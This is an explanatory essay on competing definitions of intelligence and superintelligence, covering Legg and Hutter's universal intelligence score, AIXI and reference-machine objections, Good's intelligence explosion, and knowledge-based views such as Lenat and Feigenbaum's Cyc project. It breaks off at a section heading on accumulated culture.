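# Intelligence as knowledge plus real-world capability, and whether superintelligence is a coherent concept

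## What intelligence, knowledge, capability and superintelligence mean

Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the word describes anything definite, whether anyone could build such a system, and whether more computing power would be enough. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "intelligence". Some writers define it as the ability to achieve goals, while others define it as acquired knowledge combined with the ability to act on things and people. The same machine can therefore count as intelligent under one definition but not the other.

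Suppose a system knows more medicine than any doctor and diagnoses diseases more accurately than a panel of specialists, but cannot examine a patient, order a blood test or sign a prescription. A general practitioner knows far less but does all three every day. Which of them is more intelligent depends on whether intelligence means knowledge alone or also includes the capability to act on it.

Parts of this case already exist. The headline of Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) asserts the knowledge half, and the legal barrier to prescribing has begun to ease. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients. In October 2026 Utah added a pilot for first prescriptions, limited to acne. TechSpot's *Utah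 will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described that pilot as running without direct human oversight, while WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case. Under either account, permission to prescribe does not change the software's medical knowledge.

### The basic terms

Knowledge is the information and skill a system has already acquired, as distinct from its ability to acquire more. Capability is what a system can do when given a task and the means to act on it. Power is the ability to change one's environment, including through tools, money, authority and other people's cooperation. In the medical case, the missing signature reflects only a lack of power. The missing examination is harder to classify. Doctors learn to feel an enlarged liver by practice, so a system with a robotic hand might still lack the skill. *The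 singularity overview and framework* (2012) observes that if power means the capacity to act in the real world, one might think a being could be super-smart and have none.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Effective compute adjusts that amount for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the calculation, the same amount of compute counts as three times as much effective compute.

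Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the level of the median human and expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

"Intelligence" has no agreed definition. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) examines six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and predictive accuracy. Chen's method comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who dealt with a similar disagreement over "probability". Carnap held that definitions of loose everyday words are better or worse rather than right or wrong, depending on how close they stay to ordinary use, how exact and simple they are, and how much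 they help scientists state laws. He also found that some people used "probability" to mean how strongly the evidence supports a claim, while others meant how often an event happens in the long run, and that no wider concept covered both. People who disagree about intelligence may likewise have different things in mind that no single concept covers.

Suppose intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This idea underlies the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure of average success over all computable environments. On this definition, how the system compares with the doctor in the medical case depends on the means each may use. With the same clinic, staff and prescription pad, the system may well treat patients better than the doctor. With only the means each has now, the doctor helps more patients. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence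 as Strange Intelligence*, warn that the second kind of comparison can be unfair. A language model on a server in the desert with no power source will fail at everything, but humans would also fail at most goals in the deep sea. A system that excelled only at medicine would still do worse than the doctor across the whole range of human tasks.

If intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to act, the doctor is more intelligent than the medical system, and Utah could narrow the gap by changing its rules. It would be odd if a regulator could make a machine more intelligent, so anyone who adopts this definition has to explain which obstacles reduce a system's intelligence and which only restrict what it can do. Chen proposes a similar definition, that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. The medical system would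 do very well on the first part and badly on the second.

### Solving new problems and using what one has learned

These verdicts don't show how the system or the doctor would cope with a disease that nobody has seen before. Psychologists have distinguished the ability to handle new problems from learned knowledge since 1943, when Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is a general power to see relations between things, familiar or not. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that were first formed through fluid ability but no longer need fresh insight. The definitions have hardly changed since. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* describes fluid intelligence as dealing with novel problems that earlier knowledge cannot solve, and crystallized intelligence as the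 ability to understand and use culturally valued knowledge.

Evidence from brain injuries was one reason for the split. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses letters between the two psychologists to show that Cattell took over and renamed a distinction of Donald Hebb's. Hebb had tested patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute after operations for epilepsy. One man scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on tests without language, one of which he failed completely. Another man's IQ score rose from 83 to 94 after he lost tissue from both frontal lobes. Hebb doubted that this man was unimpaired and thought the test was at fault. He reasoned that a person may need intellectual power to find a better way of doing something but not to keep doing it, so a test full of practised responses can miss the damage.

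The other reason is that reasoning and knowledge change differently with age, which a single score would hide. Kaufman (2021), in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, reports that the ability to solve new problems quickly peaks in the late twenties, levels off, and falls by about five IQ points a decade from the mid-forties. Facts and skills learned through schooling and culture increase until about 60, once researchers allow for differences in education. On these averages, a 60-year-old doctor is near the peak of her learned knowledge but seven or eight points worse at solving new problems than she was in her mid-forties, though Kaufman adds that the averages do not tell us about any particular person.

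Kaufman also thinks that a division into two is too simple. Most test designers now use a model with perhaps as many as twenty broad abilities. Of the three psychologists it is named after, John Carroll believed that a general factor lies above these abilities, and John Horn did not. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

Crystallized ability comes close to knowledge as defined above, and fluid ability helps a person acquire more of it. Neither includes the external means to act, such as the authority to prescribe drugs. Hebb argued that abilities mature at about the same rate in a growing child, so it is useful to speak of a general level, but that disease or injury can affect them so unevenly that a combined score is useless. Chalmers (2010) raises a similar doubt about artificial systems in *The Singularity*, since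 abilities that rise together in humans need not rise together in machines.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence traces to the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that had only the potential of a small lizard. For a far larger sum, they could build one with the potential of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Explosive progress in science would follow. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

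Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its lasting form. Good named the machine and defined it, in a passage Chalmers quotes, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

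The argument depends on the word "all" because it includes machine design. A machine that beat everyone at law, medicine and poetry but was mediocre at designing machines would not start an explosion. Better design is also not enough by itself. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Improvement never stops, but the total levels off about 21% above the starting point. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the related objection that humans might design a superhuman AI that is still not adequate to set off the explosion.

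The argument does not need most of the other abilities. Chalmers restates it without the word "intelligence", using any ability, such as programming, whose growth brings a proportionate growth in the power to create systems that have it. Science, wisdom and the capacity to seize control may or may not grow along with programming, and each has to be considered separately.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its present name and definition. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from getting on with people and judging wisely to creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as hold a conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any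 intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Most later writers use this wording, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote.

This definition concerns cognitive performance, so in the medical case a missing signature does not count against a system. It also requires breadth, so no amount of medical knowledge would make the system superintelligent. It does not specify how much "greatly" means. Chalmers wanted a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom's early definition compared the machine with one brain, while theirs compares it with a large corporation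 or a whole research field, so a system could meet one definition and not the other.

### Coherence, possibility and the sufficiency of compute

People who argue about superintelligence are often answering different questions. The first is whether the concept is coherent, meaning that "greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains" describes a property that a system could definitely have or lack. The second is whether such a system is possible, given physics and what engineers can do. The third is whether compute alone would produce one, without new ideas or new information from the world. Anyone who answers yes to the third question must also answer yes to the first two, but a person can accept the first two and still answer no to the third.

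A concept can be coherent even if no instance of it is possible. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, by definition earns the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but Genewein and colleagues explain that no computer can run it and real systems can only approximate it. Similarly, Good had a clear idea of a machine with more than human intelligence but allowed that some limit might keep machines from reaching that level, though he thought this unlikely.

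Chalmers accepts that superintelligence is coherent and possible but doubts that more compute is enough to produce it. In 2010 he gave better than even odds to human-level AI before 2100 and found the step from there to superintelligence plausible, but he thought software was the main obstacle and hardware trends were a poor guide. He also treated speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that merely thinks faster is not more intelligent. Under that distinction, compute that adds only speed could never be sufficient. Whether compute is enough also depends on how it is defined. Effective compute already includes better algorithms, so someone who says that more effective compute is enough is counting new ideas as compute.

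The pace of progress is a separate question. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow explosively. Even exponential growth can be slow. For example, at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. His argument is against superintelligence arriving suddenly, and it doesn't rule out a gradual arrival.

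Chilson and Schwitzgebel question whether superintelligence is a coherent concept. They accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but argue that reducing it to a single quantity requires arbitrary choices about which tasks to count and how much weight to give each. If they are right, there is no single answer to how far a system is above us, although we can still ask how good it is at programming or diagnosis.

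The literature contains five main positions, and a person can hold more than one. Some people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, a definition that sets no limit at the human level. Others define it as knowledge plus the ability to act in the world, and argue that a system must gain both from the world because calculation alone cannot supply them. A third group expects that enough computation, with methods much like today's, will produce superintelligence. A fourth argues that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because strengths and weaknesses cannot be combined into a single quantity. A fifth focuses on power, because what a system can do to the world depends on what it controls and who cooperates with it.

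## The view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals

Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals can treat superintelligence as a point far along a scale that already includes animals and people. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the standard version of this view in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, looked for common features, and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts.

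This definition counts any mental ability that helps achieve goals. Reasoning, planning and learning qualify, and so would a useful ability that no human has. The human level therefore has no special place on the scale. A rat copes with more kinds of situations than an ant, and a person with more than a rat, and there is no obvious reason for the series to end with people. IQ cannot extend the scale beyond people, because an IQ score only gives a person's position relative to other people. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and new technology would keep changing the population they were compared with.

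The words "wide range" exclude specialists. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

### The Legg–Hutter score

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses in each round how many of two coins will land heads. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this scheme.

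Their formula combines the agent's results in every computable environment:

score(agent) = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results can reproduce them.

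Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. The weights have to be unequal, because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

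The formula ranks simple agents in the order one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores very low, and so does Deep Blue, because it can only play chess, which carries little weight. A program that records which action has brought reward after which observation scores higher than both. A program that remembers two rounds scores higher still, as does one that plans two steps ahead. In one example, only the planner will regularly climb a playground slide, because the reward comes only on the way down.

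Nobody knows where humans fall in this order. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. The usual definition of superintelligence concerns only domains *of interest*, but the formula gives most of its weight to environments with very short programs, few of which resemble medicine or politics. A machine could therefore in principle outscore every human and still be a poor doctor. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, mention restricting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, though a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees.

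### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises this score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg wrote the score down. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially gives simpler ones more credence. After each observation, it shifts credence towards the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then calculates the reward it could expect from every course of action under each hypothesis, averages these rewards weighted by credence, and takes the action with the highest average. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because experiments that are likely to lead to larger rewards later already have a higher average.

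AIXI has the best average score, but it doesn't win in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note, except that the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player will have learned the pattern by then and will say yes without hesitation, while a less intelligent player who hasn't spotted it might say no and survive. The score is meant to reward the choice that was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

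No computer can calculate K in general, so none can run AIXI or compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating scores by testing agents on a large sample of environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to turn the definition into a practical test. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can only ever check for some regularities.

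AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory deals with this problem.

### How the choice of reference machine changes the order

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a task that takes one instruction on one machine may take fifty on another. The score therefore needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer on which all the programs run. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing this machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

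An example with three environments shows how this happens. Agent A is very good in one of them and poor in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in that one and good in the other two.

| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | K on machine 1 (weight) | K on machine 2 (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 (0.5) | 2 (0.25) |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 (0.125) | 3 (0.125) |

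On machine 1, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.0875 = 0.5125, so A is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.6375, although neither agent has changed.

The usual defence, that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference, does not hold for the ranking of agents. Any universal computer can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program of fixed length, so switching machines adds at most that length to K. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in the mathematics of program length therefore prove only theorems that hold whichever universal machine one picks. But in the example a difference of one bit reversed the ranking, and an interpreter of just 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

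*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, although the choice of reference machine adds only a limited number of errors to pure prediction, there is no such limit on the harm it can do to an agent that acts. For any policy a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, there is a possible environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. On some reference machines, this environment has a very short program. An AIXI built on such a machine starts out almost certain that departing from the policy leads to this permanent loss of reward, which Leike and Hutter call hell. It can test that belief only by departing, and it will do so only when it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

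On an ordinary reference machine, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. An unmodified AIXI also scores almost 0 if the machine that sets the weights puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and every other first move leads to full reward. Agents that start differently then score almost 1. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

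Comparing two agents would not require weights if one dominated the other, meaning that it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No choice of weights could then reverse their order. But Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments no agent dominates any other, because for every agent there is some environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes its rival's. One agent can still dominate another within a narrower set of tasks, which is one reason to define superintelligence only over domains that people care about.

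### What the objection shows about software

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) extends this result to any claim that a program is intelligent in itself. A program does nothing until hardware runs it, and what it then achieves depends on how the hardware interprets it, so any such claim depends on an interpreter that it leaves out. René Descartes held that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI theorists use the reference machine in the same way, to connect a disembodied program to the physical world, and he calls this mistake "computational dualism".

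To fix this, he describes the mind as part of its environment and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns from examples and generalises to new cases. The best rule to learn is then the one that fits the examples while ruling out as little else as possible. He derives from this an upper bound on intelligent behaviour that no finite system can reach, and concludes that AGI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed.

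The objection works well against claims about software in the abstract, but it is much weaker against the idea of superintelligence, because a running system has a definite interpreter and gets definite results. Bennett's own scale also needs weights, and he treats all tasks as equally likely because he thinks any other choice would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. His conclusion about safety does not follow from the bound either, since a limit that no machine can reach does not show how far above humans a machine can get.

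### Replies to the objection

Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one *simple* reference machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt ranked reference machines by how easily others can imitate them, but it failed because the calculation never settles on a stable answer. Another idea is to require short interpreters between the chosen machine and some standard one, but that only moves the choice to the standard machine, and it may not exclude the bad cases. Suppose an agent will abandon its dogma only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's own figures, the bad reference machine then needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the good one. If the dogma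 is as simple as doing nothing, imitation in the other direction also takes fairly few extra bits.

People might be able to settle the choice of machine by agreement, even though they cannot settle it by proof. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could adopt one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. Anyone who wanted to include background knowledge or a preferred programming language would then add it separately, where others could see it. Physicists similarly agreed on the metre, and lengths are no less real for it. The analogy is imperfect because changing the machine can reverse a comparison, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two objects is longer.

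Knowledge can also reduce the dependence on the choice of reference machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that this choice matters only when there is little data. Predictions on different machines converge as observations accumulate, and giving the predictor existing scientific knowledge at the start speeds this up. This works for prediction because the data arrive whatever the predictor outputs. An agent that doesn't experiment never collects the data that would correct it, though it might learn from other people's experiments. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that explores more, and its average results approach the best possible on any reference machine. However, it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to have bad results or be dangerous.

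The most practical reply is to build human knowledge into the reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) does this by using a language model as that machine, so an idea counts as simple if it is easy to express in ordinary human language. The tested systems must continue sequences, such as one that alternates the weekdays in reverse order with the months. An item's difficulty is the length in bits of a hint that enables the reference model to find the answer, plus an allowance for how long the model then takes, calculated for the hint with the lowest total. Because whoever wrote the sequence can supply the hint, a weak reference model can certify items that much stronger systems fail.

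Twelve AI systems attempted 51 items, with difficulty measured in bits using Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). The systems' abilities also agreed fairly well with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from other tests (correlation 0.76). The strongest system, GPT-5.6-sol, fell to a one-in-three chance of success at about 190 bits, while the hardest item was 380 bits. The scale therefore extends beyond the best system tested, although few items are in that range.

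Hernández-Orallo also tried other reference models. By the same one-in-three standard, GPT-5.6-sol came first with both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, a model from a different family, but the order lower down changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 105 bits to 94 with Qwen3-14B, but trailed it by 97 to 125 with Phi-4. Some of this change may be due to the items, since each reference model certified its own set and Phi-4's had only 38. Still, the results fit Legg and Hutter's expectation that large differences in ability remain after a change of machine, while small ones may not.

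The test covers less than the score it derives from. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that its items are in English and lean towards Western culture. They also involve only prediction. Legg and Hutter criticised his original 1990s test on similar grounds, because the agent never has to interact with an environment. The damaging 2015 results concern agents that act, so a test of sequences cannot address them.

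### Superintelligence as Google DeepMind describes it

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter scale as a guide, without calculating anyone's score. They place AGI at one point on it, superintelligence far above that, and AIXI at the end. They see no need for exact thresholds as long as the gap between AGI and superintelligence is large. They illustrate the size of that gap with the comparison described earlier, of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology.

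The date is fixed because human ability changes over time. People with better tools, textbooks and education can do more, so a machine that outperformed every organisation of one decade might not outperform those of the next. At the extreme, a group of experts with no limit on their technology could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Experts starting from 2010 could not do that in ten years.

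They also considered a definition that doesn't mention a date, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because it could be much harder to meet if humans working with AI can keep outperforming the AI alone.

The comparison with experts avoids much of the trouble over reference machines. A system that beats the experts at virtually every task will score higher under almost any weighting of those tasks, unless the weighting concentrates on the few exceptions. However, the comparison is hypothetical. Nobody can assemble 30,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010, so one would have to estimate what they could do, perhaps from what whole research fields have achieved in a decade. That seems feasible for proving theorems, but for raising children or running a country,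 it's hard to say what would count as outperforming the experts. Genewein and colleagues add that a system that did outperform them would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, since physics and logic would still limit it.

### A label for something observed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent machines to kill everyone if people build them, think intelligence is a meaningful concept even without a formula. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they treat "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that nobody understands well yet. They note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They attribute this to something about human brains that also lets people build particle accelerators and invent agriculture, which they describe roughly as the ability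 to predict and steer the world. Some critics reply that the ability to steer the world is simply power.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a system intelligent based on what it can do, regardless of how it does it. If a machine did world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects would be just as large even if some people denied that it was truly intelligent. They compare this to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. Humans also made fire long before they understood combustion, so people might build such a machine without first defining intelligence.

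This answers one charge of vagueness well, because a word can refer to something real before anyone can define it. Chen recounts Carnap's example of the word "fish". People used to count whales as fish, and zoologists later replaced the everyday word with a narrower concept that was more useful to science. Earlier generations were still referring to real animals when they said "fish". On this view, "intelligence" is still an everyday word that science has yet to replace with a more useful concept.

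Another objection is that "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning when a machine is better at some things and worse at others. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't resolve this, because humans beat chimpanzees at every task that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, and so come out ahead however one weighs the tasks. The weights do matter for a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but manages a shop worse than a teenager. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they worry about machines that outperform humans in all domains, for which the weights don't matter either. This reply is fair, but it makes the concept clear only for the extreme case. The fire analogy has the same limit. A fire is dangerous whether or not anyone has defined fire, but a person deciding whether to evacuate needs some way to tell a dangerous fire from a harmless one.

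The comparison with chimpanzees also mixes what human brains can do with the knowledge that people have collected and passed on, and both contribute to the difference that Yudkowsky and Soares observe. Humans 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but like chimpanzees, they had no laboratories, libraries or universities.

### What this view does with knowledge

Legg and Hutter treat knowledge as a means of achieving goals. They discuss the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person has, and object that a library might be intelligent by that standard. Knowledge may help an agent do well in an environment, or even be necessary, but it counts only if the agent can use it for some purpose. Their formula has no term for knowledge, which affects the score only through the rewards it brings.

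Legg and Hutter also distinguish knowledge from intelligence by how long it takes to solve a problem. Experience lets an adult avoid mistakes that a child makes, but the child may learn faster. They treat solving a hard problem immediately as a sign of experience. Solving it eventually may take only patience, since anyone can try millions of possibilities. They see intelligence as learning to solve the problem as quickly as it allows, which is close to what Cattell called fluid ability.

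The formula does not fully preserve this distinction. It adds up rewards from the first move, so an agent that starts with useful knowledge scores higher than an equally fast learner that starts with none. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison for a trained language model is an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

Leike and Hutter describe the extreme case, a table that lists what AIXI would do up to some fixed step. Because later rewards count for less and less in their version of the score, this table can score almost as high as AIXI itself. No one could compile such a table, but it shows that an agent that cannot learn anything can get a nearly perfect score. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table, filled with answers to every possible question, to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence.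 Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds across a huge range of problems, it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or looks up the answers.

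## The view that intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to act in the world

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, knowledge matters only through the rewards it brings. Other writers think intelligence consists of knowledge and the ability to use it on things and people. This definition has no single author. Psychologists, AI researchers and anthropologists have each defended parts of it, and they disagree about how the parts fit together.

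### Psychologists who include the environment

David Wechsler, whose adult intelligence test became the most widely used in the United States, defined intelligence as a person's overall capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment". According to Pearson's *David Wechsler, PhD*, he saw intelligence as an effect rather than a cause, and thought that personality and other non-intellectual traits contribute to it. On this view, two people who reason equally well could differ in intelligence because one gives up more easily.

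Lancaster University's *Intelligence* cites Robert Sternberg's 1985 definition of intelligence as mental activity directed toward "purposive adaptation to, selection and shaping of, real-world environments". An office worker who can't concentrate in a noisy room might adapt by learning to ignore the noise, shape her environment by persuading her manager to move the printers, or select a new one by finding another job. An IQ test may give some indication of how fast she learns, but little of how well she persuades people or chooses jobs.

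Sternberg later preferred the term "successful intelligence". *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) quotes him defining it as skill in achieving whatever a person wants within their own sociocultural context, such as good grades or a career in basketball. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but it covers only the environments in one person's life rather than every computable environment.

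Sternberg distinguished practical intelligence from analytical and creative intelligence, as Psychology Concepts' *Intelligence* notes. Practical intelligence relies on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and rarely put into words. Knowing when a manager is ready to hear bad news is an example.

Phillip Ackerman distinguished intelligence as process, which includes reasoning and memory, from intelligence as knowledge. He argued that psychologists underrate adults when their tests mostly measure process. A 55-year-old surgeon can perform heart surgery that the brightest novice cannot, even if she has become slower at abstract puzzles. Ackerman considered the surgeon's knowledge part of her intellect, not just a product of it.

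### Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle

In AI, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who built programs that stored the rules human experts use, made the strongest case that intelligence depends on knowledge. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) describes intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution among what looks like an immense number of possibilities. Their "knowledge principle" holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about the subject, and much less because of general methods of reasoning.

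Their main example was Dendral, a Stanford program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules. They counted how many structures remained possible for one chemical formula, C20H43N, as the program received more kinds of chemical knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
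| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

A computer 43 million times faster could have made up for this knowledge by searching blindly, but in 1965 it was easier to get the knowledge from a chemist. Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued that speed helps less as problems grow. If each extra move in a game multiplies the work by 30, a machine a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead. Knowledge, by contrast, can remove whole branches of the search. They accepted that speed alone might be enough for a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, and fast search contributed a great deal to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997.

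The table also supports including the ability to act in the definition of intelligence, although Lenat and Feigenbaum did not use it that way. Narrowing about a million structures to one required rules for reading NMR data, and those rules can't be applied until someone puts a sample in an instrument.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules could bring a program up to the level of a typical practitioner in a narrow field. But programs like Dendral failed completely outside their own field. A skin-disease program, for example, might diagnose a ten-year-old car with reddish spots as having measles. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on common sense and on analogies with other subjects, so Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a machine would need most of what an ordinary adult knows.

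### The Cyc project

Lenat had started to build such a machine, called Cyc, in 1984. People would first enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn faster by reading, and it would do its own research when it reached the limits of human knowledge. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum forecast that a useful knowledge base would need fewer than a million frames, which are structured entries for concepts. They expected building it to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

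The early figures were close to the plan. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported about a million hand-written axioms after a person-century of work. But the expected acceleration never came. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is four times the forecast cost and ten times the forecast labour, and Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc had some practical value, and Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among its users. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, admires the attempt but acknowledges that many people dismiss it as a failure.

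Cyc's failure counts against Lenat's method more than against the knowledge principle. He and Feigenbaum thought that programs could not learn enough by themselves to get started, and they dismissed the hope that a big enough neural network would solve the problem. One of their examples was the word "pen", which means an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and a writing instrument in "The ink is in the pen". Large neural networks now handle such sentences easily, and they learned to from text. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that understanding language takes an enormous amount of knowledge, but people did not have to type it in.

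Cyc also tested only the knowledge half of the definition. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that the knowledge principle might not apply to perception and movement. They planned to describe these activities to Cyc in enough detail for it to understand people doing them. Cyc could therefore have stored the fact that doctors feel for an enlarged liver without being able to examine a patient itself.

### Accumulated culture and the stranded explorers

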